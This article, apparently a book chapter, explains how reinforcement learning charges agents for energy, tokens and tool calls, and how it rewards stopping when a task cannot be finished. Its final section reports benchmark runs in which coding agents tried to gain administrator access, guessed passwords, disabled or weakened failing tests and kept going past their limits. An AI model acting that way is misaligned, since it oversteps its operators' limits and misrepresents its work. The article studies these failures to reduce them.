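where η is a step size. If the agent exceeds the limit, λ rises. If the agent stays below it, λ falls, though never below zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes λ as a learned price, which is a good way to see how limits and weights are related. The agent still trains on a weighted penalty, but the algorithm finds the weight.

For example, suppose the vacuum cleaner with returning dirt is limited to one move per five steps, and the agent finds the best interval between moves after each update. With λ at 0, it moves at every step and exceeds the limit by 0.8 moves per step. If η is 1, λ becomes 0.8. The best interval at that value is exactly 5 steps, so λ stops changing. If η is 2, λ rises to 1.6 and the agent moves only every seventh step. λ then takes seven more updates to fall far enough for the agent to move every fifth step. Any fixed cost between about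 0.73 and 1.03 points per move would have had the same final effect as the limit.

*ECO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train a 70-centimetre humanoid robot to walk. It limited motor energy to 60 joules in 24 seconds, or 2.5 watts, and set a second limit on the asymmetry of the gait. On the real robot, at about 0.12 metres per second, the policy used 1.75 watts on average, compared with 3.91 for a policy trained with a fixed energy penalty and 9.12 for a conventional planning controller. The update printed in the paper has a minus sign before the excess, which would lower the multiplier during a violation, but in the experiments the multiplier rose, as it should.

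In simulation, Huang and colleagues tried fixed energy weights across three orders of magnitude. Low weights didn't reduce energy use, and high weights made the robot fall. Setting the energy limit also took a search. They started from the roughly 100 joules that the fixed-penalty policy consumed and tested five limits down to 20 joules. The lowest limit that still allowed steady walking within the training time was 60 joules. But this search was short and easy to interpret, because the limits were in joules and the starting point was known.

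Bohez and colleagues required a minimum speed and minimised power. With a minimum of 0.5 metres per second, their simulated robot exceeded the target by 0.05 and used 143 watts, while the robot trained with the best fixed weight on power exceeded it by 0.13 and used 251 watts. At 0.1 metres per second, though, a robot trained with a fixed weight came just as close to the target and used less power, 104 watts against 127. Requiring a minimum speed also stops the robot from meeting the constraint by standing still, as it could with an energy limit.

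### Where limits go wrong

A cost per move leads the agent to move less when the task gets easier, but a limit gives it no reason to save moves once it is within the limit. Suppose the children leave home and each clean square now has only a 1% chance of becoming dirty per step. With a cost of 1 point per move, the agent goes from moving every 5 steps to moving every 15. With a limit of one move per 5 steps, it still moves every 5 steps, although 95% of its trips lead to a clean square.

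A limit can also become too strict when the task gets harder. Huang and colleagues raised their energy limit from 60 to 80 joules for faster walking, and they suggest relaxing it when the robot is about to climb stairs. If no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier keeps rising. The simulated robot that Bohez and colleagues trained used about 55 watts when it stood still, so a limit of 50 watts might well be unreachable. The penalty on power would then grow at every update until the reward for walking no longer mattered.

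Even a reachable limit can make training unstable. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out that the standard update sets the multiplier by adding up past violations, as an integral controller does. The multiplier keeps rising until a violation ends, and by then it is often too high. Their version also responds to the current violation and to how fast the cost is changing, which reduces the resulting oscillation. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that this version still oscillates and frequently breaks limits. They report up to 74% fewer violations with a more elaborate controller.

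Studies disagree on how much tuning matters. *CSPO* (2026) found that a high starting multiplier often makes a standard method too cautious, while a low one can allow long violations. Huang and colleagues started at zero, varied the step size a hundredfold and ended near 60 joules each time. *Posterior Inference in Latent Space for Scalable Constrained Black-box Optimization* (2025) compared a fixed multiplier with an adaptive one on two search tasks, a different kind of problem. The fixed one did as well or better, which the paper attributes to noisy early estimates of whether the limits hold. An adaptive multiplier is therefore most useful when the algorithm can measure the cost reliably.

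Training with several limits at once is harder still. When Huang and colleagues added limits on self-collision, foot speed at contact and foot clearance, their robot stayed upright for much less of each run. They suspect that a humanoid has few ways of walking that satisfy every limit, and that costs on very different scales disturb the learning. *Goal-Oriented Bundle Management and Flow Control for Deep-Space Communications via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles the difference in scale by dividing each cost's excess over its limit by a typical size before updating its multiplier, which leaves the limits unchanged.

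A limit on average cost also does little to limit the cost of any single run. *Saute RL* (2022) measured safety costs while a simulated car learned to reach goals. With the method from Stooke and colleagues, the average cost was 13.7, but the worst 1% of runs had costs of 83 or more. Adding the remaining budget to the state, so that the agent could respond when little of the budget was left, reduced the average to 0.22 and the 99th percentile to zero. The car's task score fell only from 2.91 to 2.81.

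For limits that matter at every moment, such as the highest torque a motor can withstand, Kordos and colleagues used another method. When the robot exceeds a limit, the algorithm treats the run as though it might have ended there, with a probability that grows with the excess, so the robot loses part of its current and future reward. This discourages violations only while the expected future reward is positive. The robot broke its worst-affected limit in 0.5% of steps, compared with 13.3% under the conventional reward. When they wrote the same limits as fixed penalties, only one of three penalty weights produced a stable trot, and with that weight the robot broke the worst-affected limit in 1.9% of steps. With no limits, it did so in 53.4% of steps.

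They kept energy as a weighted penalty. It makes sense to limit torque but penalize energy, because a motor has a torque that it can't safely exceed, and staying far below it has little benefit. Energy has no such threshold, and every joule saved is worth something. A weight is easier to specify when the designer can say what a unit of the cost is worth, for instance from the price of electricity or the life of a battery. A limit is easier when the designer knows a physical maximum or the minimum performance the job requires.

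### Introducing the cost gradually

If a penalty suits a trained agent but keeps an untrained one from attempting the task, the designer can start with a smaller penalty and raise it during training. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, multiplied the penalty terms for a four-legged robot by a factor that grew during training, and chose its starting value to keep the robot from standing still. On the real robot, the policy used an average of 78.1 watts of mechanical power, compared with 97.3 for the best earlier controller under the same commands. It also followed the commands more accurately.

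Kordos and colleagues raised their energy weight linearly over 12,000 training iterations. Li and colleagues trained without an energy penalty for 1,900 iterations, until the robot had learned to climb with its propellers, and then added the full penalty for another 4,000. A multiplier that starts at zero has a similar effect without a schedule, because the weight on energy rises only while the agent exceeds the limit. Bohez and colleagues set a minimum speed as the limit, and their robots learned to move fast enough before they began to save power.

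The main evidence for introducing the cost gradually is that agents have failed when it applied from the start, such as those that stopped pursuing sparse rewards. Li and colleagues delayed the energy cost but didn't train a version with it from the beginning, so we can't tell from their results how much the delay helped. A gradual start isn't always necessary. Fu and colleagues kept their energy weight constant, and their robot stood still early in training, around iteration 500 of 15,000, before it learned to walk. It had a dense reward for speed, so even a small movement forwards earned some reward.

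Introducing the cost gradually also can't make up for a final weight that is too large. All five robots that Li and colleagues compared could already climb when the energy cost was introduced, but at a weight of 8, most later attempts didn't clear a single step.

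## Charging language models for reasoning and tool calls

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token takes computing time. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often using thousands of tokens. Many models can also call tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs Python code, and each call adds delay and sometimes a fee. The most common reward for training these models does not penalize token use or tool calls.

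When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, developers often give a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write this as a per-token reward that is zero for every token except the last, which receives the score for the whole response. Without discounting, the total reward equals that score.

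A correct answer therefore earns 1 whether it takes 500 tokens or 5,000. The model loses no reward for the extra tokens, just as the vacuum cleaner loses none for extra moves between two clean squares. If the extra tokens make a correct answer even slightly more likely, they increase the expected reward. The only limit is the maximum length of a response.

### Comparing attempts at the same question

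A widely used training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, set out in detail. The model writes a group of attempts at each question, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward r with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes tokens more likely if they come from attempts with a positive advantage, and less likely if the advantage is negative. If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question, even if one attempt took ten times as many tokens as another.

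GRPO can also encourage long responses through the way it averages over the tokens of each attempt, independently of the reward. Each token's weight is the advantage divided by the attempt's length. If two wrong attempts both earn zero reward, but one has 1,000 tokens and the other 10,000, the weights are −0.00058 and −0.000058, so training discourages each token of the longer attempt a tenth as strongly. Among correct attempts, training reinforces each token of the shorter ones more strongly.

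Changing the algorithm, for instance by dividing every attempt by the same constant, corrects this bias but still leaves extra tokens without a penalty. Adding a token penalty does not remove the bias. If a model writes too much, either problem or both may be responsible. If mainly its wrong answers have grown longer, that would suggest a problem with the algorithm, though hard questions also tend to produce long, wrong answers.

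Responses don't always get longer when the reward ignores length. Peng and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with RLOO, rewarding only correctness. RLOO compares each attempt's reward with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Responses grew from 1,683 to 1,921 tokens on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but shrank from 12,158 to 11,202 on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition. Accuracy rose on both.

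Much of the reasoning that language models write out is unnecessary. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, split a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning at points where its next word was uncertain, often at words such as "wait" or "maybe". They then deleted later segments and had the model answer from the rest. On 500 competition problems, dropping the last segment saved 26.8% of the tokens and lowered accuracy only from 92.8% to 92.6%. Dropping the last four saved 67.4% and lowered accuracy by 8.6%.

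### A price per token

The simplest remedy is to subtract a small amount for each token, but only from correct answers:

reward = 1 − γ × length if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

Here γ is the price of a token, not a discount factor. Suppose a model can work through a question in 6,000 tokens and be right 90% of the time, or write 1,000 tokens and be right 50% of the time. Its expected rewards are:

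| Attempt | Chance of being right | No penalty | γ = 0.00002 | γ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 tokens | 90% | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 tokens | 50% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

At the higher penalty, the long attempt earns a reward of 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36 and the short one earns 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.45, so training favours guessing. The two rewards are equal when γ is about 0.00008.

Whether guessing is a mistake depends on what a correct answer is worth. If tokens cost $10 per million, a correct answer is worth 50 cents at a γ of 0.00002 and 10 cents at a γ of 0.0001. A designer who would pay only 10 cents for a correct answer might prefer the guess, but one who chose 0.0001 because it looked small has made the same error as a roboticist who judges an energy penalty by its weight alone.

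A high per-token penalty γ can make a long correct answer score lower than a wrong one. A wrong answer earns zero at any length, but a correct answer's reward is negative once the answer exceeds 1/γ tokens. At a γ of 0.0001, that limit is 10,000 tokens, which is less than the average length of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses on AIME 2025. Because the penalty doesn't apply to wrong answers, it also gives the model no reason to give up early on a question it cannot answer.

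Because GRPO normalizes rewards within each group of attempts, the size of the per-token penalty γ cancels out when every attempt is correct. Suppose all four attempts at an easy question are correct, two with 400 tokens and two with 600. At a γ of 0.00002, the rewards are 0.992 and 0.988. Their mean is 0.990 and their standard deviation is 0.002, so the advantages are +1 and −1. At a γ of 0.0001, the rewards are 0.96 and 0.94, but the advantages are still +1 and −1.

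Without a penalty, a group with two correct and two wrong attempts also has advantages of +1 and −1. So on a question the model always gets right, saving 200 tokens affects training as much as being right instead of wrong does on a harder question. Lowering γ doesn't help unless γ is so low that rounding or a safety constant in the code hides the difference.

### What uniform penalties did

Peng and colleagues trained DeepScaleR, another model with 1.5 billion parameters, using GRPO with a plain length penalty. On AIME 2025, the average response fell from 8,301 tokens to 6,437 and accuracy fell from 31.1% to 27.5%. Accuracy fell more on the easy school problems, from 86.9% to 77.2%, as responses shrank from 1,700 tokens to 224.

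This only partly fits their explanation that a fixed penalty is too harsh on hard questions, which need long answers, and too lenient on easy ones. The AIME result fits the first half, but the penalty was also harsh on the school problems, possibly because of the cancelling price.

*Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses RLOO instead of GRPO for its own method because earlier studies had seen GRPO collapse suddenly when the reward included a length penalty. The paper also tests an existing method with a plain length penalty. That method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the school problems from 78.5% to 84.3%, but lowered its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30.0% to 25.8% as the average response shrank from 12,256 tokens to 5,386. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the same method did not lower accuracy on AIME 2024, which went from 51.5% to 52.1%.

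Fixed token budgets, which work like the limits on a robot's energy use, lowered accuracy more. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a method that trains a model to use a set number of tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model then used about 4,000 tokens per AIME problem instead of more than 10,000, but its accuracy fell from 52.3% to 43.5% on the 2024 exam and from 37.5% to 28.7% on the 2025 exam.

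Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. The losses from fixed budgets are too large to attribute to one or two problems, but each loss of about 4 points under plain penalties amounts to little more than one problem.

### Charging less on hard questions, or only for waste

Peng and colleagues change the length penalty by comparing a correct attempt's length only with the lengths of other correct attempts at the same question. They then multiply the penalty by the share of attempts that were correct. If 14 of 16 attempts succeed, the multiplier is 0.875. If only 2 succeed, it is 0.125, so training can focus on finding a correct answer. They also convert each length to a score between 0 and 1 so that one very long response can't dominate the group.

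Yu and colleagues also use a bounded penalty. A correct answer loses at most 0.2 points, split between its length and its number of reflection words, such as "wait" and "hmm". It still always scores higher than a wrong answer. In the earlier example, the long attempt would earn at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while guessing would earn at most 0.5.

The split depends on how much the model reflects. If it uses up to 40 reflection words, 0.05 of the 0.2 points apply to reflection and the rest to length. If it uses more than 80, 0.15 points apply to reflection. Yu and colleagues justify the focus on reflection partly by observing that wrong answers contain more of it. This is weak evidence that reflection causes errors, because they also found more reflection on harder problems.

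Li and colleagues try to find the reasoning steps that contribute nothing. They split the reasoning into steps of roughly equal length and measure how much each step raises the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. A correct response longer than the median correct one in its group incurs a penalty in proportion to the excess, and most of that penalty goes to the steps that raised the probability least. The method requires a known correct answer during training, and it may undervalue checking, since a check that confirms a correct result raises the probability very little.

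Jiang and colleagues penalise even less of the text. They take the shortest correct attempt in the group as a reference. In longer correct attempts, they penalise only the tokens beyond that length where the model was most uncertain what to write next. They don't penalise earlier moments of uncertainty, which may lead to a useful change of approach.

All four studies tested the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, though on different sets of mathematics problems:

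| Penalty | Average accuracy before and after | Average tokens before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Plain length penalty, tested by Peng and colleagues | 65.0% → 64.6% | 6,612 → 4,747 |
| Scaled by success rate (Peng and colleagues) | 65.0% → 68.5% | 6,612 → 4,908 |
| Reflection words and length (Yu and colleagues) | 55.4% → 61.2% | 7,558 → 3,331 |
| Unhelpful steps (Li and colleagues) | 47.7% → 53.4% | 9,775 → 3,486 |
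| Late, uncertain tokens (Jiang and colleagues) | 64.9% → 68.7% | 6,467 → 3,048 |

Jiang and colleagues also tested a uniform penalty on their problems. It shortened responses almost as much as their own method, to 3,123 tokens, but lowered accuracy to 62.9%.

The accuracy gains of several points in the table can't all be credited to shorter reasoning, because the "before" figures come from models that had not yet had this round of training, and practice on mathematics problems raises accuracy by itself. Training on correctness alone took Peng and colleagues' model from 65.0% to 68.1%, so their penalty accounts for only 0.4 of the 3.5 points gained. With DeepScaleR, which had already been through reinforcement learning, the penalty cut responses from 4,522 tokens to 3,095, while accuracy slipped from 72.5% to 72.2%. It is safer to conclude from these studies that models can use a third to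 a half fewer tokens with little or no loss of accuracy than that shorter reasoning makes them more accurate.

It is also unclear how much adapting the penalties to difficulty contributes. When Yu and colleagues fixed both penalties at 0.1 for every response, accuracy rose by 5.5 points and responses were 47.5% shorter, compared with 5.8 points and 53.1% for the adaptive version. Removing the reflection penalty and keeping a small length penalty reduced the accuracy gain to 1.4 points. In that study, the choice of what to penalize mattered far more than adjusting the penalties to the question.

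Jiang and colleagues found something similar when they penalised random tokens instead of uncertain ones. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 500 competition problems was 88.5%, compared with 91.7% for their method and 92.7% before training. Random penalties also produced the shortest responses, 1,734 tokens against 2,103, so some of the lost accuracy may come from cutting more.

### Tool calls that the model doesn't need

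An answer-only reward does not penalize tool calls either. In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) show a trained model that used tools even for elementary arithmetic. They found that existing methods produced very few attempts without a tool during training, so the algorithm had almost no evidence about whether the model needed one.

Their method, EAPO, creates this evidence. Of every 16 attempts at a question, at least two must do without tools: the prompt forbids them and the software refuses any call. EAPO then reduces the reward for unnecessary calls. Let c be the number of calls in an attempt, c_min the smallest number in any correct attempt at the same question, and d the share of attempts that failed. The original reward R, which is 1 for a correct mathematical answer, becomes

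[d + (1 − d) × e^(−β(c − c_min))] × R

where β sets the strength of the charge. Suppose β is 0.5 and a correct attempt makes two calls more than necessary. The exponential is then e⁻¹, or 0.37. If 12 of the 16 attempts succeeded, d is 0.25 and the attempt keeps 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.37, or 53% of its reward. If only 2 succeeded, d is 0.875 and it keeps 92%. With the β of 1 that Chen and colleagues used in their main experiments, the figures are 35% and 89%.

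Early in training, most attempts fail, so the penalty starts low and grows as the model improves. It doesn't need a schedule like the ones roboticists use for energy penalties. Chen and colleagues found that different values of β gave similar performance for roughly the first 25 training steps.

The multiplier also shrinks the penalty for incorrect formatting, where R is −1. With 12 successes, a β of 0.5 and two excess calls, a badly formatted attempt loses 0.53 points instead of 1. A designer could avoid this by applying the multiplier only to positive rewards.

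On nine benchmarks, EAPO scored 7–10% higher than GRPO in relative terms and made 18–25% fewer tool calls, depending on the model. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average score rose from 54.2 to 58.2. That model's average number of tool calls fell from 2.87 to 2.08 on questions about facts but rose slightly in mathematics, from 0.96 to 0.99.

After EAPO, the model still made many avoidable tool calls on the school word problems. It had answered 90.2% of them correctly without tools before this training. Afterward it answered 92.0% correctly but still made about one call per problem, possibly because the tool-free attempts during training came with an instruction not to use tools. The model may have learned to solve problems without tools when told to, but not to decide when it could do without them.

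### Four ways to charge for translation

Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Translate-R1*, studied a tool that is essential for some inputs and useless for others. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks in 22 languages and let it call a much larger model for translation up to twice per response. When the reward did not penalize calls, the model called the translator twice on nearly every input. The second call was often pointless because it translated only a number or a letter, which is the same in every language.

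They then compared four ways of penalizing tool calls. A flat penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each call. OTC, a published method, gives more reward to correct responses that use fewer calls, including correct guesses made without a translation. A group-relative penalty shifts reward from correct attempts with more calls to correct attempts with fewer, whenever at least one attempt without the tool is correct. The fourth, their own, works like the third but applies only if a minimum number of attempts without the tool are correct, a condition they call a gate.

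The table gives the average reward for each version, with tool use in brackets. Tool use of 100% means two calls on every question.

| Charge | Maths, widely used languages | Maths, low-resource languages | Multiple choice, widely used languages | Multiple choice, low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.3 (1%) | 30.1 (7%) | 82.3 (0%) | 49.3 (1%) |
| None | 64.3 (88%) | 62.8 (93%) | 82.3 (77%) | 76.0 (66%) |
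| Flat | 65.7 (1%) | 51.5 (28%) | 82.0 (0%) | 48.7 (1%) |
| OTC | 66.0 (2%) | 42.2 (23%) | 82.7 (0%) | 50.2 (2%) |
| With the gate | 65.3 (27%) | 61.2 (56%) | 80.7 (20%) | 74.5 (48%) |

Like the flat penalty and OTC, the group-relative penalty without a gate led the model to stop translating text it couldn't understand. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to lucky guesses. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a four-option question without translating the text, and guesses each time because it can't understand it. The chance that at least one answer is correct is 90%, so a penalty without a gate nearly always applies. If the gate requires six correct answers, the chance that the penalty applies falls to 0.4%. In a language where the model answers correctly 80% of the time, the chance of passing the same gate is 80%.

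Luck doesn't fully explain why the flat penalty failed, though. Each call subtracted 0.1 points, while translating raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions in low-resource languages by about 27 percentage points, or 0.27 points of reward. Even with two calls, the gain exceeded the 0.2-point penalty, so the best policy under this reward still used the translator. As with the robots that stood still although walking would have scored better, the problem seems to be in the training. The model rarely translated at the start, and it may have learned from easy languages to avoid the tool before it learned how much translation helped with the others. Jayarao and colleagues also report that changing the size of the penalty made no difference. This could be because their algorithm, like GRPO, divides by the spread of rewards. When all attempts are correct, their rewards differ only by the penalty,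 so dividing by the spread cancels out its size.

The gated version kept nearly all the benefit of free translation at 66% of the cost. On nine languages absent from training, it kept 85% of the gain in mathematics and 94% in multiple choice for low-resource languages, while the flat penalty and OTC kept at most 60% and 12%. In widely used languages, it still translated a fair number of questions for no clear gain, and its multiple-choice score was slightly lower than before training.

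### Budgets and judgements of need

In some tasks, the reward encourages extra tool calls. In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks that need several calls in a row, such as finding an invoice and then refunding it. Part of the reward is the share of required steps that the model completes. More calls give the model more chances to complete a required step, so it learns to make too many.

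One reward design penalizes only the tool calls beyond a budget that grows with the task. If a correct solution takes n calls, the budget is 1.5n, rounded up, so a four-call task has a budget of six. The penalty is proportional to the number of excess calls divided by the budget. The designer has to know how many calls a correct solution takes, which is easy for generated training tasks but not for most real requests.

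With this budget, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 29.0 on a test of multi-step tool use. It scored 25.0 with no efficiency penalty and 22.4 with a budget of exactly n. Abdelaziz and colleagues call the budget of n flat, but it also grows with the job and differs only in having no slack. The comparison is therefore evidence for leaving some room to explore, but it doesn't test a budget that is the same for every job. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Generating the training data with a different model, with nothing else changed, lowered the score on this test by 6.4 points, almost as much as removing the slack did.

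Another approach is to assess each call separately. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems. They added an irrelevant label, such as a made-up web index number, to all the factual questions. The model learned to search when it saw the label. It searched on 40.1% of school mathematics problems when they had the label, compared with 0.9% when they didn't. Accuracy was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it, so a reward based only on the answer would have barely changed.

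The model developed the habit only with search, which it had learned to use well. Labels suggesting programming on the mathematics problems had little effect on its use of Python, and its mathematics had barely improved in training. Training that improves a model's performance on a task can therefore also strengthen a bad reason for using a tool.

Yang and colleagues then had a second language model judge each call and subtracted 0.5 points for every unnecessary one. Searches on the labelled mathematics problems fell to 0.2%, and accuracy was 92.8%. The penalty is large, since two unnecessary calls cancel the whole reward for a correct answer. The judge's standard is also whether a competent model would need the tool, which is wrong for a weak model that may need a calculator where a stronger one doesn't. EAPO and the gated translation penalty avoid this problem because they depend on what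 the model being trained can do without the tool.

### Learning the price from people

When an agent works with a customer, it can also waste the customer's time. In *RideWay*, Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) estimated how people weigh extra tool calls against extra messages. Their benchmark has 58 Chinese-language tasks in which an agent books rides for a simulated user. Human annotators first played the agent in each task, and only the calls and messages an agent uses beyond the annotators' median numbers for that task count as excess.

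Annotators then compared pairs of successful runs on the same task and chose the more efficient one, without seeing the counts. Han and colleagues gave each run a cost

C = a × extra calls + b × extra messages

and assumed that the probability of preferring run 1 to run 2 is 1/(1 + e^(C₁ − C₂)). This is the same kind of model that developers use to learn rewards from human preferences. The values of a and b that best fit 320 judgements were 0.1235 and 0.2448, so an extra message weighs about twice as much as an extra call. For example, a run with three extra calls costs 0.37 and a run with two extra messages costs 0.49. The model predicts that people would prefer the first 53% of the time.

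A failed run scores zero and a successful one scores e^(−C). In one test, an agent made 18 extra calls while booking a ride to a McDonald's, partly because it searched for five wrong places before using the destination it had been given. It completed the task but scored about 0.11. Of the 24 agents tested, the one with the highest success rate, 87.4%, ranked tenth on this measure.

The model correctly predicted 78.7% of the judgements on tasks not used for fitting. It was right in 90.6% of cases where the runs differed in messages, but in only 50% where they differed only in calls. Two annotators agreed on 78.3% of the pairs that differed only in calls, so people see differences there that a count of calls does not capture. Some extra calls needlessly repeat a search, while others check that the driver can reach the pickup point in time.

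The two-to-one ratio is less certain than the fit suggests. Giving calls and messages equal weight predicted 77.3% of the same judgements, nearly as many as the two-to-one ratio did. Most of the judgements came from one annotator, and all concerned ride-hailing in China. The judgements also reflect what bothers people when they read a transcript, which may not include the price of the calls, so a designer who pays for each call would have to add that price separately.

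Han and colleagues built their score to evaluate agents, not to train them. If it were used as a training reward, it would penalize a useful check as much as a pointless search. Because the score also requires success, the agent would still have a reason to run checks that the task would fail without, but no reason to run any others.

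## Rewarding an agent for stopping when it cannot finish

The ride-booking score gives every failed run zero, whether the agent gives up after two calls or two hundred. A training reward for correct answers alone also treats all failures the same. An agent that can't finish gains nothing by admitting it, and if further attempts carry no penalty, it has no reason to stop. A designer can reward an honest report of failure, but the reward must be neither too small nor too large.

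### When giving up pays

Suppose success pays 1, an honest report that the agent can't finish pays s, and a run that ends in any other way pays 0. Further work would succeed with probability p and cost c on average. Continuing is then worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c = p − c

and stopping is worth s, so the agent should continue only if

p − c > s

If c and s are both zero, the agent should continue whenever it has any chance of success. If c is 0.05 and s is 0.2, it should stop when p is below 0.25. If the designer raises s to 0.9, the threshold rises to 0.95, and the agent abandons a task it would finish nine times in ten.

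This calculation assumes that the agent forfeits s if further work fails, for instance because the run hits a time limit. But an agent can often make one more attempt and still report honestly if that attempt fails. If p and c describe that single attempt, continuing is worth p + (1 − p)s − c, which exceeds s when p is greater than c/(1 − s).

| Cost c | Stopping reward s | Continue above this p if failure forfeits s | Continue above this p if the agent can still stop later |
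|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The second row shows what can go wrong when designers add only a stopping reward. If attempts carry no penalty and the reward doesn't shrink with time, the agent does best by trying until its last permitted step and only then reporting failure. A small penalty per step, like the one that gets an agent out of a penalty-free cycle, gives it a reason to report sooner.

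The probability p also changes during a run. Suppose a search tool is broken 20% of the time, and a working one returns a useless result 30% of the time. The chance that the next search helps is 56% at the start, 38% after one useless result, 19% after two, 7% after three and 2% after four. If one helpful result completes the task, an agent that can stop later and is under the conditions in the third row of the table should give up after the fourth useless result. Stopping after the first would be too early, because the next search would still have a 38% chance of completing the task.

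### Coding agents at a dead end

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested what coding agents do when p is close to zero. Their benchmark, ImpasseBench, starts with 102 software repair tasks that an agent can solve and adds one of twelve faults to the environment. Six faults need outside help, such as a source folder that only an administrator can change. Three prevent the agent from testing its work but not from writing a fix. Two disappear when the agent tries again, and in the last, the reported bug is already gone. Because some faults are temporary and others are lasting, an agent will fail some tasks if it always gives up at the first error or if it never gives up.

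For each fault, the researchers specified what an agent must observe before it has enough evidence to choose the right response. If a software package is missing, for example, the agent must see an import error and also try to install or download the package. A program then marks the step in each run where the agent first has enough evidence. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had enough by step 5, after the system had blocked its edit, shown that the administrator owned the folder and blocked a change of permissions. But the agent kept retrying, tried to gain administrator access, disabled the failing test and stopped only when its 80 steps ran out.

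Chen and colleagues collected 19,371 runs from eight models. When a task needed outside help, the agents gathered enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after an average of 7.5 steps. They then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls, and 34.0% of runs continued to the limit. The agents could already end a run honestly by submitting their work and marking it as unverified.

The researchers then added a tool for escalating the problem to a human, with instructions to use it for lasting faults that the agent couldn't fix. The agents needed as many steps as before to collect the evidence, but they acted on it sooner:

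| Runs that needed outside help | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that exhausted the budget | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Average calls after sufficient evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that ended within ten steps of that point | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after that point | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Unsafe requests included guessing passwords and weakening the tests. All those the researchers detected came after the agent had sufficient evidence to stop, so stopping on time would also have prevented them in these runs.

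The tool caused some premature stopping. In ten runs with a temporary fault, the agent escalated without writing any fix, although the environment would have recovered after two failed calls. Nine of those runs came from GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. Those nine runs can explain at most about 4.4 points of the drop, and the rest may be chance.

Models also differed in how often they used the tool. Kimi K2.5 escalated in 82.0% of the runs that needed help, but Qwen3-Coder-30B did so in only 19.7%. For Qwen, Chen and colleagues added a monitor that detects certain combinations of errors and then prompts the agent to review what it can still do. On 102 new tasks, Qwen escalated in 42.5% of blocked runs with the monitor, up from 16.3% without it. When escalation led to a repaired environment, the share of tasks solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. On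 tasks without a fault, the success rate hardly changed.

### Does training for completion cause this?

Chen and colleagues blame training that rewards agents for completing tasks. They explain several recent incidents in which agents exceeded their operators' limits the same way. The most prominent involved OpenAI and Hugging Face.

The stopping rule makes the explanation plausible, since a reward with c and s at zero favours continuing at any p. But the experiment varied the interface and the instructions, not the reward, so it can't establish the cause. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks and reward only one of them for honest stopping. The differences between models are another reason for caution. Without the escalation tool, Kimi K2.5 used up its budget in more than 80% of the runs that needed help, while the two GPT-5.6 models never did. If the developers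 of all three reward completed tasks, something else in the training or the instructions must also matter.

The experiment also introduced a new tool and new instructions at the same time. The instructions permitted the agents to hand over unfinished tasks, and this permission alone might have had much of the same effect.

### Searching a source that has failed

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents continue because they misread the evidence. Their agents answered questions by searching ten short paragraphs, with a budget of eight actions. In some runs, the search tool returned paragraphs from unrelated questions for all or part of the run. At each step, the researchers asked a copy of the agent whether the latest result was useful, so that the question couldn't influence the run.

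The models rated a failing source's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five such ratings in a row, five of the seven agents stopped and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only 1. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right from memory.

Here, stopping means answering without further searches, so s is the chance that the answer is right. For the smaller models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, answering after five useless results succeeded 15–17% of the time and continuing succeeded at most 7% of the time, so continuing was the worse choice even with no penalty for searching. The agents did not consistently overrate their chances. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering.

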